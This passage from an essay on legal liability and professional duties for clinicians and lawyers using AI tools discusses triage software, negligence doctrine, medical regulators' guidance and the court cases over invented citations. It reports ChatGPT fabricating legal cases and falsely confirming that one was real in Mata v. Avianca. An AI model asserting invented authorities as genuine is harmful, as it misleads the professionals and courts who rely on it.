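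Courts judge conduct by what people could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see, a danger nobody then recognised. Their claims failed, and Lord Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". Allowing the same accident a few years later would have been negligent, because by then a textbook had described the danger. If the woman in the invented case had come to the hospital three months earlier, before the maker issued its warning, a claim based on that warning would also have failed, but a claim based on the beta-blocker would have been just as strong.

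### When a doctor may use a tool, and when she must

Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that software's greater accuracy alone can't create a legal duty for doctors to follow it. Her article covers English law and software that finds patterns in data, such as a triage tool trained on past records, but not chatbots.

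According to Berz, a doctor may use a tool only if it has regulatory approval, which in Britain means a CE or UKCA mark. Patients must give informed consent when the tool plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, and the doctor must still exercise her own judgement. If a tool is known to do worse for a group that includes the patient, Berz thinks the doctor may have to disclose this as a material risk. At a triage desk, it would be simpler to remove the risk by rating such patients without the tool.

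Two more conditions must hold before a doctor is required to use the tool. It must be endorsed by a respected institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service. Approval for sale shows mainly that a device is safe and meets technical requirements, whereas NICE also considers how well it works and whether it is worth the cost. The doctor must also have enough information to judge when the tool is suitable. A doctor who then declines to use it must give a better reason than general unease about computers, for example that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that it was not designed for such a patient.

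Berz divides the information a doctor needs into pre-deployment transparency and post-deployment interpretability. Before a hospital adopts a tool, the doctor should be able to learn what it is for, where its data came from and where it performs poorly. Once the tool is in use, each output should come with information that helps her interpret it. The screen might show which facts about the patient mattered most, how uncertain the result is and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. The doctor needn't see every step of the calculation, but Berz thinks a recommendation nobody can question gives weak grounds for requiring her to follow it.

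The first stage matters more for triage, because an explanation can falsely reassure a nurse who doesn't know what the software leaves out. Berz acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores can confuse clinicians as well as help them. A plain statement before adoption that the tool does not account for medicines would have helped the woman in the waiting room more than an explanation.

One of Berz's arguments against a duty to follow the more accurate machine is less persuasive. She says that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this particular doctor, so a claimant would have to show that it was better in this case. That helps an unusually good doctor, but a weak doctor can't defend herself by saying she differs from the average, because the law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner. Berz's other argument applies to both doctors,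 because a tool's average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it works for a patient from a group on which nobody has tested it.

### Two triage claims

If the 79-year-old had a serious infection, waited four hours at level 4 and suffered lasting harm, in England she would probably sue the hospital's NHS trust rather than the nurse. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), trusts that use AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they stay responsible even if they give the work to someone else.

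If NICE had endorsed the tool, Berz's approach would at first treat reliance on it as reasonable. The trust would lose that advantage if staff had ignored a limitation stated in the official guidance or the instructions, or clinical signs that contradicted the tool. The nurse could argue that the warning never reached her, but the trust could hardly argue the same, because it was responsible for receiving such warnings. The beta-blocker would count against both. Berz is also more cautious about tools that mainly speed up work, and the evidence for TriageGO is strongest on speed.

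Whether the hospital kept records could decide the claim. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, an employer had failed to measure workplace noise as the law required, so the court viewed a deafened employee's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records similarly if the hospital had a duty to keep them. A trust that can't show what the nurse entered, what the screen displayed and why she accepted the rating might therefore be worse off than one whose records reveal a mistake.

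The woman must still prove that the wait caused her harm. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 45 per cent chance of full recovery, and the wait reduced this to 20 per cent. Her claim would probably fail, because she was more likely than not to suffer lasting harm even with prompt treatment. If the figures were 55 and 30 per cent, she could win full compensation, although the wait had reduced her chance by the same 25 percentage points. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance alone.

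In the second claim, the tool correctly puts a young man with a headache at level 2. The nurse sees nothing wrong and moves him to level 4, and he collapses from a bleed in the brain. On Berz's account, overriding the tool isn't negligent in itself. The court would ask whether an authority had endorsed the tool for such patients, whether the nurse could tell why it had flagged him, and why she disagreed. If she had examined him again, worked through the paper scale and recorded a clinical reason, she would have a reasonable defence, and a much better one than saying that the tool flags everybody.

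The nurse might point out that most flags are false, since only 19 per cent of the patients flagged in the earlier example of 2,000 arrivals were emergencies. But the law also considers how bad the harm could be and how burdensome a precaution is. Learned Hand later put this as a formula in which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that one in ten emergencies comes to serious harm when a nurse dismisses a flag without another look. Dismissing 53 flags this way would then seriously harm about one patient. Spending five more minutes on each would take about four and a half hours, a small burden for preventing a serious injury if the second look works. Berz warns that such calculations need reliable figures, which hospitals often lack.

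No court appears to have decided either kind of claim. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few cases about liability for AI have reached the courts. The best guide to English law is a statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges. The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton point out, but judges are likely to take it seriously. It concludes that existing law can deal with harm from AI, and Clyde & Co take it to mean that the *Bolam* test still applies. DAC Beachcroft report that under the statement a professional may be liable for failing to use AI when other members of the profession would have used it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the final statement also covers cases in which a breach was one contributor to the damage. Causation may therefore sometimes be easier to prove than in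 the example above.

Parliament could still change the position. A national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately. The Medical Protection Society welcomed the commission's concern that clinicians might become a "liability sink" but complained that it made no specific proposals on product liability.

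### What medical bodies ask of individuals

A patient can't win a negligence claim unless she has suffered harm, but a professional regulator can act without an injury. It could in principle discipline not only Ruth but also Hanna, who deleted the warning but whose patient, by luck, was unharmed. What a regulator can demand depends on whether its documents are binding or only advisory.

In the United Kingdom, doctors need a licence from the General Medical Council (GMC) to practise. The GMC's *Good medical practice* (2023) uses "must" for a legal or ethical duty that a doctor has to meet, or be able to justify not meeting. It uses "should" for duties that may not apply, or that circumstances outside the doctor's control may prevent her from meeting. Doctors must keep up to date with "guidelines and developments that affect your work", stay within the limits of their competence and, when they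 can, prioritise patients by clinical need. The GMC doesn't treat every departure from these standards as serious. It considers whether the conduct was persistent and what the doctor's working conditions were.

None of these paragraphs mentions AI, but the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains how they apply to it. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they make when using new technology and should discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. Those who create, test and update the technology remain responsible for that work. The page also restates doctors' binding duty to report incidents in which a device, including software, has put someone at risk.

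In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the licensing boards but can't discipline anyone. Its advice is more detailed and demanding than the GMC's. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says that physicians should know about a tool's design, training data and outputs. They should be able to give a reason for following a recommendation and should record why they depart from one. Merely implementing a recommendation may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If the software is too complex to explain step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

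Such a requirement suits a planned treatment decision better than a busy emergency department. If writing down a reason took one minute, someone who triaged 40 patients a shift would spend 40 minutes on it. It would be more sensible to require written reasons only for overrides and for patients in groups where the tool is known to be weak. Santangelo and colleagues set a more practical standard of knowledge. They want clinicians to recognise a tool's intended use, unusual patients and implausible outputs, and they explicitly don't expect every gynaecologist to become a data scientist.

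According to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) puts the final responsibility on the physician, even when an employer supplied the AI. Its guidance says hospitals should give physicians training and reports on each tool's performance, but a board that licenses only individuals can't make hospitals do this. In 2026 the FSMB announced that it would draft new recommendations, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

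The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body, states in its Principles of Medical Ethics that a physician shall continue to study and apply scientific knowledge. Its policy on AI focuses on what others owe physicians. The AMA holds that liability should fall on whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and that an organisation that requires physicians to use a system, and so stops them from reducing the risk, should bear the liability. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in this conclusion, but the principle is close to the one Lawton and colleagues defend.

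| Document | What it asks of a doctor | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| GMC, *Good medical practice* | Keep up to date, work within one's competence, report device incidents | Yes, and serious breaches can put a licence at risk |
| GMC, page on AI | Apply those duties to AI and discuss its limitations with patients | Advice on how to meet binding duties |
| FSMB, 2024 guidance | Know the tool's design and data, give reasons, record departures | No, but state boards may draw on it |
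| AMA, Principles of Medical Ethics | Continue to study and apply scientific knowledge | Not on non-members, unless a state adopts them |
| AMA, policy on AI | Little, since it mostly says what makers and employers should do | No |

None of these documents covers the triage nurse. Nurses in the United Kingdom are regulated by the Nursing and Midwifery Council, whose code requires them to maintain the knowledge and skills they need for safe practice but has no specific guidance on triage software. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees British health regulators, noted in April 2026 that guidance for professionals who use AI was limited. In September, the PSA and 38 regulators and registers promised to develop shared principles (PSA, 2026). Until they do, a nurse and a doctor who rely on the same triage rating will have different guidance on what they should know about it.

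### Lawyers and invented cases

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. In its comment on the competence rule, the ABA has said since 2012 that lawyers should keep abreast of "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Most states have adopted the comment in some form. This duty is more explicit than any in *Good medical practice*, although a comment only helps to interpret the rule.

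The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion from July 2024, applies the rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable and up-to-date understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, though they needn't become experts. How much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer generally can't charge a client for time spent learning to use a tool that she will use regularly for other clients. A nurse has no client to charge, so she has to learn in her own time unless her hospital gives her time for it.

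The best-known failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal judge decided in June 2023. Roberto Mata said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed a filing that cited cases which didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and when the court asked for copies, the two men submitted fake texts of the cases, also generated by ChatGPT.

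Schwartz said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. Not knowing this was slightly more excusable in early 2023 than it would be now, but it didn't explain why he stood by the cases after others had questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had failed to check their filing and then acted in bad faith.

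In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two such failures together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who cite false cases risk contempt proceedings. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it. A hospital manager who emails a warning but never checks whether anyone has read it fails in the same way.

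Some American judges have since decided that small fines don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about using AI in this way. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were made up. The court refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations.

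### Why a citation is easier to check

A lawyer who cites a case is asserting that it exists and supports a particular point. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case in a few minutes, before the court relies on it. If a filing cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to find and read in part, checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. That check will find every invented case, however unreliable the chatbot that supplied the citations.

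A nurse cannot look up the correct triage level. She can work through the paper scale, but the result is a second opinion that may also be wrong. If she re-triaged every patient by hand, she would also do all the work the tool was supposed to save.

A lawyer's duty and a triage nurse's duty therefore require different kinds of knowledge. A lawyer can avoid citing invented cases without understanding language models, because she only has to read each case before citing it, a duty much older than the models. She doesn't need the software maker's help, so courts have had little sympathy for lawyers who didn't know that chatbots invent things. A nurse can't verify each rating, so she has to know in advance which ratings to doubt. She depends on the maker to disclose the tool's weak points and on the hospital to pass them on. *Mata* doesn't show that a clinician who accepts a wrong rating is as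 careless as a lawyer who cites an invented case.

Some legal work is more like triage. A chatbot may cite only real cases but omit the one that decides the dispute, and checking every citation won't reveal the omission. To catch it, the lawyer has to know the law well enough to suspect that something is missing, or search independently. Goldberg's lawyer, Minh, would have failed his client in this way if he had relied on a tool whose legal sources were a year old.
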